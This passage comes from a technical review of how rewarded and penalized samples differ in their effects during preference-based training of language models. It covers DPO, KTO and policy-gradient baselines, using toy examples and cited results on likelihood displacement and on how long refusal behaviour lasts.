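# Asymmetric learning from positive and negative feedback in preference-based training of language models

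## How feedback changes a model, and five meanings of "asymmetry"

In preference-based training, developers adjust a language model according to judgements of its answers. A paid rater, another model or a checking program marks some answers as better than others. Training then makes answers like the better ones more likely and answers like the worse ones less likely. Approval and disapproval may not have equal effects. A hundred approved answers might change a model more than a hundred disapproved ones, or less, and the effects of one kind might last longer. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they use the word "asymmetry" for different quantities.

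### Probabilities and gradient steps

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A three-token refusal whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Responses can be hundreds of tokens long, which makes the product tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The log-probability of this refusal is about −1.02. A log-probability is at most 0 and has no lower limit, so the log-probability of a response with probability 0.9 can rise by only about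 0.1 but can fall by any amount.

Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it. The gradient of a response's log-probability is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises that log-probability fastest, and its length measures how steep the rise is. A gradient step moves the parameters a little way along this direction, or against it. Lambert reduces reinforcement learning on language models to one expression:

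$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ are the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\Psi$ is a number that scores the response. Training makes the response more likely if $\Psi$ is positive (a rewarded sample) and less likely if $\Psi$ is negative (a penalized sample).

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives that, for a single token, the gradient of the standard training loss with respect to the logits is the model's probabilities minus the target probabilities. If the training text continues with "Sorry" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the training step raises the logit for "Sorry" in proportion to 0.8 and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other responses gain whatever probability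 a penalized response loses. A training step that only lowers one response doesn't specify which others gain.

### How judgements enter training

In the oldest method, demonstration, developers collect good answers and train the model to reproduce them token by token. The training data contains no answers marked as bad.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons. Raters see two responses to the same prompt, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wi-fi. If they prefer the response that declines, it is called the chosen response, and the one that gives instructions is called the rejected response. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to give any response a score, called the reward. The difference between two rewards determines the predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. For example, rewards of 2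 and −1 correspond to a 95% chance that a rater prefers the first response. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and gradient steps adjust the language model using those scores. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which established this approach in 2022, used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

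Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Training widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, measured relative to a frozen copy of the model.

When a program can check an answer, nobody needs to rate it. In Lambert's example, the task is to sum all primes below 20, and a response earns a reward of 1 if it ends in 77 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model writes four answers and one is right. If the reward itself were the weight, the right answer would get 1 and the wrong ones 0, and the wrong ones would lose probability only because the right one gained. Most algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, instead subtract a comparison level, called the baseline, from the reward. If the baseline is the average reward of 0.25, the right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer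 has −0.25, so training also lowers the probability of the wrong answers directly. Whether a mediocre response counts as a success or a failure therefore depends on the baseline as well as the response.

Training data also differ in where the responses come from. On-policy data are responses that the current model has just produced, like the four answers above. Off-policy data come from another model, an older version of the same model, or a fixed dataset. Olmo 3's developers, for instance, took chosen responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. In work on preference pairs, Lambert notes, "on-policy" often also covers responses from the checkpoint at which preference training began. The distinction matters here because a model seldom produces responses to which it assigns very low probability, whereas a fixed dataset may contain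 many.

### Five quantities that can be unequal

The simplest asymmetry is in the sample weight, the number by which the loss multiplies each sample's gradient. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, call it the gradient coefficient and use it to compare methods. It is 1 for every token of a demonstration. In rejection fine-tuning, where developers sample answers and train only on the correct ones, it is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. In the primes example, the single success has three times the weight of each failure, but the failures together weigh as much as the success. Anyone can calculate this kind of asymmetry from the formula and the scores, because it is a property of the method, not of the model.

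Two samples with equal weights can still have gradients of different sizes. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reports that the size of a token's gradient, taken over all parameters, is roughly proportional to 1 minus the token's probability. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that tokens with probability below 0.2 gave a gradient 409% as long as the full one, and tokens above 0.8 gave one 50% as long. (A part can exceed the whole because the contributions of different tokens partly cancel.) An unlikely token has a large gradient whether training raises or lowers its probability. But if the penalized responses in a dataset happen to be less likely than the rewarded ones, their gradients will tend to be larger too, and this effect of probability will look like an effect of negative feedback.

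In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) blame DPO's failures on "the dominant influence of rejected responses on the loss function". DPO multiplies the gradients of both responses in a pair by the same sample weight, so the dominance must come from the gradients themselves or from how they change the probabilities.

Most studies of preference training plot the change in log-probability, but its scale can mislead. A fall in probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 changes log-probability as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.09, although the first moves almost no probability. *SPS* (2026) describes the first situation, in which penalizing a token of negligible probability barely affects that token, while the most likely token gains probability. The gap between chosen and rejected responses can also mislead, since it can widen while both lose probability, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points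 out.

Developers care more about behaviour on new prompts: how often the model refuses, agrees or answers correctly when it meets a request that was not in training. For small steps one formula links this to the quantities above. The change in the log-probability of any response $v$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(v) \approx \nabla_\theta \log \pi(v) \cdot \Delta\theta ,$$

the inner product of that response's own gradient with the step just taken, a relation on which *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) builds its analysis. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the influence of one example on another into three factors: the similarity of the two, the gap between prediction and target, and the normalization that keeps probabilities adding up to 1. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same decomposition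 to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The formula also gives a null hypothesis, which is that under plain gradient descent the sign of the feedback creates no asymmetry by itself. Suppose two copies of a model each take one gradient step on the same response with the same small weight, one to make the response more likely and the other to make it less likely. The two steps are exact opposites, so to first order their effects on every other response are also equal and opposite. Any difference has to come from unequal weights, from rewarded and penalized responses being different responses, or from steps that are too large or too numerous for the approximation to hold.

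The last quantity is durability, which is how much of a trained behaviour remains after a stated amount of further training on something else. The other four can't determine it, because they describe the model no later than the end of the original training.

### One refusal, five answers

A toy model illustrates the disagreement. It has one adjustable number, $r$, and three possible responses to an unsafe request. Raising $r$ by 1 adds 1 to the logit of a polite refusal, 2 to the logit of a blunt refusal and nothing to the logit of compliance. A rater sees the two refusals and prefers the polite one.

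Both samples get a weight of 1. The gradient of each log-probability is the response's own coefficient minus the average coefficient, which at the starting probabilities below is 0.8. That makes 0.2 for the polite refusal and 1.2 for the blunt one, six times as much. Raising the first and lowering the second gives a net push on $r$ of 0.2 − 1.2 = −1. One step with an exaggerated learning rate of 1 has this result:

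| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (chosen) | 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.37 |
| Blunt refusal (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.03 | −1.37 |
| Compliance | 0.30 | 0.56 | +0.63 |

The chosen and rejected responses had equal weights but unequal gradients. Training achieved its objective of widening the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, even though the chosen response became less likely. The refusal rate on the first prompt fell from 70% to 44%, whereas training on the chosen response alone would have raised it to 75%. On a new unsafe prompt, whose refusal logit changes by the same amount as $r$, the refusal rate fell from 80% to 60%.

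Models that behave almost identically after training can differ in how well that behaviour survives further training. Suppose $r$ is the whole logit of refusal against compliance on some prompt, and two training runs end with $r$ at 4 and at 7. The resulting models refuse 98.2% and 99.9% of the time, a gap that a test of a few dozen samples would probably miss. If later training on code then lowers $r$ by 3.5 in both, the first refuses 62% of the time and the second 97%.

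The toy example is contrived, because all three responses depend on one number, but real models also share parameters among responses, though less crudely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used DPO to train two small models to refuse unsafe prompts more often. Each model wrote its own pairs of responses, and for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, as in the toy example. The chosen refusals lost probability during training, which the paper calls likelihood displacement. Refusal rates on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain the result. When the pairs came instead from an existing dataset of human-labelled responses, the chosen responses gained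 probability and the refusal rates did not collapse.

### Safety behaviour and why its durability matters

Safety behaviour here means behaviour that developers train into a model to prevent harm, above all refusing harmful requests. It has to survive any later training, and there is usually more. Lambert describes the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 recipe, which trains a model on about a million demonstrations, then on about a million preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. By 2026, according to Lambert, leading commercial models go through many rounds of training. Customers then fine-tune models on their own examples, which may have nothing to do with safety.

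Further training need not erode what a model learned earlier. Lambert cites Tülu 3, which kept its capabilities across a broad set of tasks during reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Refusals may not persist as capabilities do, however. A developer who can produce the same refusal rate by rewarding refusals or by penalizing compliance would want to know which method's effect lasts longer under further training.

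Three questions follow. The first is whether rewarded and penalized samples change a model by different amounts when their weights and starting probabilities match, and if so, in which of the five quantities. The second is what models of human and animal learning predict, since many of them use separate learning rates for better-than-expected and worse-than-expected outcomes. The third is how to measure the asymmetry in a language model without mistaking the effect of an unequal weight or an unlikely response for an effect of negative feedback itself.

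## What the mathematics of pairwise objectives shows

Reward models and DPO both learn from pairs of responses. If either method favoured one kind of feedback by design, the bias would appear in the formula that turns a pair into a training step, and that formula is short enough to check by hand.

### One weight for both responses

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response a reward of $r^+$ and the rejected response a reward of $r^-$. Its loss for the pair is

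$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ gives the predicted probability that a rater prefers the chosen response. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, raising $r^+$ reduces the loss exactly as much as lowering $r^-$ by the same amount. Misjudged pairs get larger corrections. In the earlier example, with rewards of 2 and −1 and a predicted probability of 95%, the gradient of the loss with respect to each reward has magnitude 0.05. If the two rewards were swapped, both magnitudes would be 0.95.

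DPO inherits this property. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a language model can stand in for its own reward model. The implied reward of a response is a constant $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability under the frozen reference model. The margin of a pair is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's:

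$$M = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} .$$

The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta M)$, and a gradient step moves the parameters in proportion to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,(g^+ - g^-) ,$$

where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. One number multiplies both gradients. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) follows it through training: every pair starts with a margin of zero, where the sigmoid equals 1/2, and the weight falls as the margin grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a pair whose margin has reached 50 keeps a little over 1% of its initial weight. This decline matters in practice, since Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could make the model degenerate. But it slows the push on the chosen response and the push on the rejected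 response together, so the sample weights stay equal from the first step to the last.

### A contrary result, and the coordinates behind it

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same loss. They write $x_1$ for the chosen response's current probability divided by its reference probability, and $x_2$ for the same ratio for the rejected response. (Neither has anything to do with the prompt $x$.) The loss becomes $-\log[x_1^\beta/(x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta)]$, with partial derivatives

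$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{\beta s}{x_1}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_2} = \frac{\beta s}{x_2} ,$$

where $s$ is short for $\sigma(-\beta M)$, the factor that also appears in the DPO gradient. Dividing the size of the first derivative by the size of the second leaves $x_2/x_1$. Before training both ratios are 1. Once training has raised $x_1$ and lowered $x_2$, the quotient drops below 1, and Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of chosen ones. They use this to explain complaints that DPO teaches models to avoid bad answers without teaching them to give good ones. The paper is pure theory and leaves experiments to future work.

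The derivatives are correct, but they measure how the loss responds to a change of fixed size in $x_1$ or $x_2$, and the same change is a different proportion of each. If $x_1$ is 2 and $x_2$ is 0.5, a change of 0.1 is 5% of $x_1$ and 20% of $x_2$, which is why the loss is four times as sensitive to $x_2$. Switching to log-probabilities multiplies each derivative by its own variable, which gives both the same magnitude, $\beta s$.

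For the same model and the same pair of responses, the relative size of the two derivatives depends on the coordinates used. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument with raw probabilities, where the chosen response's derivative divided by the rejected one's equals the rejected probability divided by the chosen probability. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected response 0.4, and training has moved them to 0.15 and 0.3. The rejected response's derivative is then twice the size of the chosen one's by Feng and colleagues' ratio, but half the size by Yan and colleagues'. In log-probabilities, the two derivatives are equal in size.

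Training changes these quantities only through the parameters, so the chain rule multiplies $\partial L/\partial x_1$ by the gradient of $x_1$ with respect to the parameters, which is $x_1 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$. The factor $x_1$ cancels the $1/x_1$ in Feng and colleagues' derivative. The same happens for $x_2$, so the DPO gradient has a single weight shared by both responses. *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio to justify a rebalanced variant of DPO. It gives the example of a chosen response with probability 0.10 and a rejected one with probability 0.02, where the signal on the rejected response is five times as strong. But it also states that DPO's gradients with respect to log-probabilities are "balanced by construction".

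Other papers have still adopted this argument. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, apply the ratio to models that take images as well as text, and infer that training leans towards rejecting. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, write each gradient as $\nabla_\theta\pi/\pi$ and warn that it becomes extremely large as the rejected probability approaches zero. But the numerator shrinks in proportion to the probability, so a small denominator alone does not make the quotient large. For a single token, the length of the quotient, with the gradient taken over the logits, is at most $\sqrt{2}$.

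Cho and colleagues attribute the dominance of rejected responses to the concavity of the logarithm, which is the coordinate effect again. Their better point is that the loss can approach its minimum by driving the rejected probability to zero, whatever happens to the chosen probability.

### Equal weights, unequal movement

What the two responses actually do after a step is a separate question from how heavily the step weights them. Take a single position in a text where the model has three possible tokens: the chosen one with probability 0.2, the rejected one with 0.1 and some other with 0.7. Treat the three logits as the parameters. A DPO step raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected logit by the same amount and leaves the third alone. Moving them by +0.5 and −0.5 gives:

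| Token | Before | After | Change in log-probability | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.200 | 0.302 | +0.41 | +10.2 |
| Rejected | 0.100 | 0.056 | −0.59 | −4.4 |
| Other | 0.700 | 0.642 | −0.09 | −5.8 |

The step suppressed more than it promoted when measured in log-probabilities, but it promoted more than twice as much as it suppressed when measured in probabilities. Feng and colleagues' conclusion is about the rate at which probabilities change, so the example goes against it.

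If the chosen token instead starts at 0.1 and the rejected one at 0.2, the same step takes them to 0.167 and 0.123. The chosen token moves slightly more in log terms (+0.51 against −0.49), and the rejected token moves more in percentage points (−7.7 against +6.7). Both comparisons are reversed from the previous case, although the weights and signs are the same, so in this example the starting probabilities determine which token moves more.

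Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give the general rule for small steps. With $g^+$ and $g^-$ again the two gradients, and $C$ the learning rate times the shared weight,

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+) \approx C\,(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^-), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y^-) \approx C\,(g^+\!\cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2) .$$

How each response moves depends on the squared length of its own gradient and the overlap between the two gradients. In the table's example, the squared lengths are 1.14 and 1.34 and the overlap is 0.24, so the rule predicts changes of +0.45 and −0.55, near the true values. In the simplest form of likelihood displacement, the chosen response must fall because the overlap exceeds the squared length of its gradient. This happened in the earlier example of the polite and blunt refusals, where the gradients were 0.2 and 1.2, so the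 overlap was 0.24 and the squared length for the polite refusal, the chosen response, was 0.04.

The same rule can also raise the probability of both responses while the margin still widens. This happens when the rejected gradient is the shorter one and the overlap is large enough. Yuan and colleagues observed both joint rises and joint falls on TL;DR, a summarization dataset. They report that the rejected gradient is often the longer one, which makes a joint fall the more familiar outcome, and they show for simplified models that the overlap grows as the responses share more tokens. DPO can therefore be asymmetric in gradient size and in the resulting change in log-probability, but this asymmetry comes from the responses in the dataset and from how the model represents them.

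### Pushing one token alone

Training on pairs makes it hard to see what a reward or a penalty does by itself. In the same three-token example, with a learning rate of 1, a single gradient step that rewards the token with probability 0.1 raises its logit by 0.9 and lowers every other token's logit by that token's probability. A step that penalizes it does the reverse.

| Token | Before | After an upward push | After a downward push |
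|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed token | 0.100 | 0.325 | 0.024 |
| Second token | 0.200 | 0.216 | 0.144 |
| Most likely token | 0.700 | 0.459 | 0.832 |

The pushed token's log-probability changes by +1.18 or −1.43. This apparent asymmetry between reward and penalty comes from the large step. The first-order prediction is a change of 1.34 in either direction, but the logarithm of the softmax denominator curves upwards, which lowers every token's log-probability relative to that prediction, by 0.16 for the upward step and 0.09 for the downward one. With a step a tenth as large, the changes are +0.133 and −0.135. The null hypothesis of equal and opposite effects therefore holds for small steps, and the departure from it grows roughly with the square of the step.

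The downward push raised the second token's logit by 0.2, yet its probability fell from 0.2 to 0.144, because the most likely token's logit rose by 0.7. The most likely token gained more probability than the penalized token lost. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove that in logistic regression, which amounts to a softmax on top of fixed features, the penalized output always loses probability and the most likely remaining output always gains it. They add that likely outputs tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose, and that the effect is stronger when the model's probabilities are already concentrated, and stronger still when the penalized output was unlikely to begin with.

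A numerical example shows that last tendency. If the penalized token starts at 0.001, the second at 0.2 and the favourite at 0.799, the same downward step lowers the penalized token by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because it was already close to zero. The second token drops from 0.2 to 0.121, a bigger fall than before, and the favourite rises to 0.879. Nearly all the change is between two tokens that received no feedback. Ren and Sutherland therefore consider off-policy data, which contains many improbable responses, risky for methods with strong penalties.

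Rewarding an unlikely token has the opposite effect to squeezing, as the table's middle column shows. It takes probability from the most likely token and flattens the distribution. To first order, a single reward and a single penalty have equal and opposite effects, but the effects differ when the updates are repeated. A token that keeps receiving rewards soon becomes the most likely one and the flattening stops, whereas each penalty on an unlikely token makes the most likely token stronger and the next squeeze more severe.

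DPO always pairs a penalty with a reward, which can prevent the squeeze. In the first example, both tokens competed at the same position, and the most likely token lost probability instead of gaining it. Ren works through this case and confirms that the squeeze cancels when the penalty and reward have equal strength and the same context. But once two responses diverge, every later token follows different text, so the penalty at one position no longer has a matching reward to cancel the squeeze.

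To test whether squeezing then accumulates, Ren trained a small model on random sequences to predict each of 16 tokens from the one before it. Training with rewards alone made its predictions flatter, while training with rewards and penalties of equal strength, on sequences of equal length, made them more sharply peaked.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* reports a similar pattern in a real but small language model. After standard DPO on Pythia-410M, the log-probability of chosen responses had fallen by 11.90 and that of rejected responses by 26.35, while the log-probability of the model's most likely outputs had risen by 5.85. The toy calculations predict the direction of these changes but can't predict their size, because they hold the features fixed, while a language model's features change throughout training.

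### Why rewards fade and penalties on fixed data need not

As a rewarded token's probability approaches 1, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits shrinks to zero. With two possible tokens and a learning rate of 1, a gradient step on a token with probability 0.99 raises its log-probability by about 0.0002, and the next step raises it by less.

A penalty does not weaken as it takes effect, because the token's own entry in the gradient approaches 1, its largest possible value, as the token's probability approaches zero. Suppose a token has probability 0.0001 and one other token holds nearly all the rest. With a learning rate of 1, a step against the first token lowers its log-probability by about 2, and the next step lowers it by about 2 again. How often such steps happen depends on the data source. A model sampling its own responses would produce the token about once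 in 10,000 attempts, so the average drop in log-probability per attempt would again be about 0.0002, whereas a fixed dataset containing the token presents it on every pass.

In DPO the shared weight does eventually slow the penalty. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 fixed pairs for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded the average log-probability of whole responses:

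| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The rejected responses fell about 2.3 times as far as the chosen ones up to epoch 100 and 3.7 times as far afterwards. The weight of easily separated pairs went to zero during the run, so most of the later movement must have come from the other pairs. Hardly any developer would repeat 100 pairs a thousand times, but so much repetition makes the drift easy to see.

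Saturation can't fully explain that run, because the chosen responses fell even though a response at −247 has plenty of room to rise. Overlap between the two gradients can cause such a fall, as can squeezing. Yan and colleagues found a related pattern in a toy network with four prompts and ten responses. The chosen responses gained probability early in DPO training and lost it later, while responses outside the training pairs gained. Yan and colleagues attribute the change to the derivative for the rejected response, which grows without limit as the derivative for the chosen response vanishes. When taken with respect to log-probabilities, both derivatives vanish together, so the observation stands but needs another explanation. The obvious candidate is that responses share parameters.

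### KTO and the comparison with loss aversion

DPO offers no way to give the two responses different weights, because the pair has only one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that does. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization takes single responses, each with a label of desirable or undesirable. Let $r$ be the logarithm of the response's current probability divided by its reference probability, and let $z_0$ be a reference point that measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference model. The loss averages $\lambda_y - v$ over the data, where

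$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the response is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

and $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ to match. Differentiating gives a sample weight of $\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, with $u = \beta(r - z_0)$. The expression is the same for both labels apart from $\lambda$. It peaks at the reference point and shrinks towards zero on either side, so KTO largely ignores responses that the model already handles well and also those it gets badly wrong. The paper counts this as protection against mislabelled data, at some risk of ignoring examples that are hard but necessary.

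Both $\lambda$s are 1 by default, but the resulting weights are not exactly equal. The drift $z_0$ can't be negative, so a desirable response's log-ratio has to rise past it before the response starts to lose weight, while an undesirable response's log-ratio starts below it. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $z_0$ at 5, a desirable response whose log-ratio has risen by 10 has about 1.6 times the weight of an undesirable response whose log-ratio has fallen by 10. The paper notes that undesirable examples saturate faster.

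The name comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value uncertain gains and losses. From experiments with monetary gambles, they estimated that the median person weights a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. By their formula, a loss of \$10 feels as large as a gain of about \$25. Applying this loss aversion directly would set $\lambda_U$ at 2.25 times $\lambda_D$.

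Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend something closer to the opposite. If $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, they advise keeping

$$\frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \in \left[1, \tfrac{3}{2}\right] ,$$

so that desirable examples carry at least as much total weight. With ten undesirable examples for each desirable one, $\lambda_D$ would be between 10 and 15 and $\lambda_U$ would be 1. They chose the range by experiment, and suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good outputs more than avoiding bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they say, giving undesirable examples the larger total may work better.

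Their tests on one 7-billion-parameter model show how much the setting matters. With $\lambda_U$ fixed at 1 and equal numbers of examples, they scored the model on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| $\lambda_D$ | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 47.0 |
| 1 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 43.0 |

The setting closest to human loss aversion, 0.5, gave the worst results on reasoning, and doubling the weight of desirable examples gave the worst results on mathematics. Neither benchmark measures refusal, so these results don't show which weighting would suit safety training.

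KTO also differs from loss aversion in how it assigns weights. Prospect theory gives the heavier weight to outcomes below the reference point, whereas KTO sets the weight by the response's label, so a desirable response keeps $\lambda_D$ even while $r - z_0$ is negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and expect it to disappear if training eventually puts every desirable response above the reference point and every undesirable one below it.

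They also find loss aversion in DPO's implied value function, which is steeper for losses than for gains. A "loss" here is a pair that the model ranks worse than the reference model did. DPO gives such a pair a larger weight, which applies equally to its chosen and rejected responses, so the steepness gives negative feedback no advantage over positive feedback.

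## What the mathematics of reinforcement learning objectives shows

DPO gives both responses in a pair the same weight. Reinforcement learning scores each response separately, so rewards and penalties can have different weights. Responses that score above a baseline are rewarded and those that score below it are penalized, so the choice of baseline affects how much of the training is reward and how much is penalty. With unlimited fresh data, however, the choice of baseline does not affect the average update.

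### Why the baseline cancels

For one prompt, the expected reward is $J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$, where $r(y)$ is the reward of response $y$. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. So

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) .$$

The gradient of expected reward is an average over the model's own responses, so developers can estimate it by sampling responses and weighting the gradient of each one's log-probability by its reward. This algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992, and PPO and GRPO descend from it.

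If every response had the same reward, changing the probabilities could not change the expected reward $J$. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ over the model's own responses must therefore be zero, so subtracting the same baseline $b$ from every reward does not change the average update.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, split the update by sign. Let a success have reward 1 and a failure reward 0, and let $p$ be the probability of success and $q = 1 - p$. Write $g_S$ and $g_F$ for the average gradient of the log-probability among successes and among failures. Then the average update is

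$$(1-b)\,p\,g_S \;-\; b\,q\,g_F .$$

The positive gradient mass, $(1-b)p$, is the total weight on raising the probability of successes, and the negative gradient mass, $bq$, is the total weight on lowering the probability of failures. Because the gradients average to zero over all responses, $p\,g_S = -q\,g_F$, so raising the probability of all the successes moves the parameters in the same direction and by the same amount as lowering the probability of all the failures. Substituting this equality into the update removes $b$ and leaves $p\,g_S$.

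A small example shows how much the labels can change without changing the update. Suppose a model has only two responses to an unsafe prompt: it refuses with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01. Its only parameter is the logit of refusal against compliance, and refusing earns a reward of 1.

| Baseline | Positive mass | Negative mass | Push from each refusal | Push from each compliance | Average push |
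|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Every update pushes the model towards refusal. The first row is training by reward alone and the last is training by penalty alone, and their average effect is exactly the same.

The share of the average update that comes from penalties equals the baseline. Most current algorithms set the baseline near the average reward, so penalties contribute about a quarter of the average update for a model that succeeds 25% of the time and nearly all of it for one that succeeds 99% of the time. As a model improves, more of the average update comes from penalties and less from rewards, but the average update is still the same as rewards alone would have produced.

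If a developer deliberately multiplies every penalty by $b > 1$, the average update on a single prompt becomes $(1+b)\,p\,g_S$, which is longer but has the same direction. The size of the increase can differ between prompts. With the average reward as the baseline, doubling the penalties multiplies the update by 1.9 on a prompt that the model gets right 90% of the time and by 1.1 on one that it gets right 10% of the time. Increasing the penalties therefore also shifts training towards prompts that the model already handles well.

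### Adding a constant to the rewards

RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Training maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is the average, over the model's own responses, of $\log[\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$. The best possible model under this objective has a known form, which Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, use as a starting point:

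$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}} .$$

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every response multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by $e^{c/\beta}$, so the factor cancels. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, give the equivalent condition that, at the optimum, $r(y) - \beta \log[\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ is the same for every response to the prompt. Adding $c$ to the rewards shifts this value by $c$ without changing the probabilities.

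Suppose the reference model refuses an unsafe request 60% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5. One developer gives refusals +1 and compliance 0, and another gives refusals 0 and compliance −1. In both cases the optimal model refuses about 92% of the time, because only the difference between the rewards matters. Adding a constant to the rewards leaves the optimum unchanged, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt, as long as it is the same for every response to a given prompt.

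So neither the baseline nor the zero point of the reward scale creates an asymmetry in the ideal case. Any asymmetry must arise as training moves toward the optimum, when samples are finite and often stale, algorithms clip some updates, optimizers rescale gradients, and responses differ in length.

### Eight responses to one prompt

Algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) sample a group of responses to each prompt, called rollouts, and calculate advantages as in the earlier primes example. With eight rollouts and rewards of 1 or 0, the advantages are:

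| Successes | Each success | Each failure | Total for successes | Total for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +0.875 | −0.875 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +2 | −2 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.875 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

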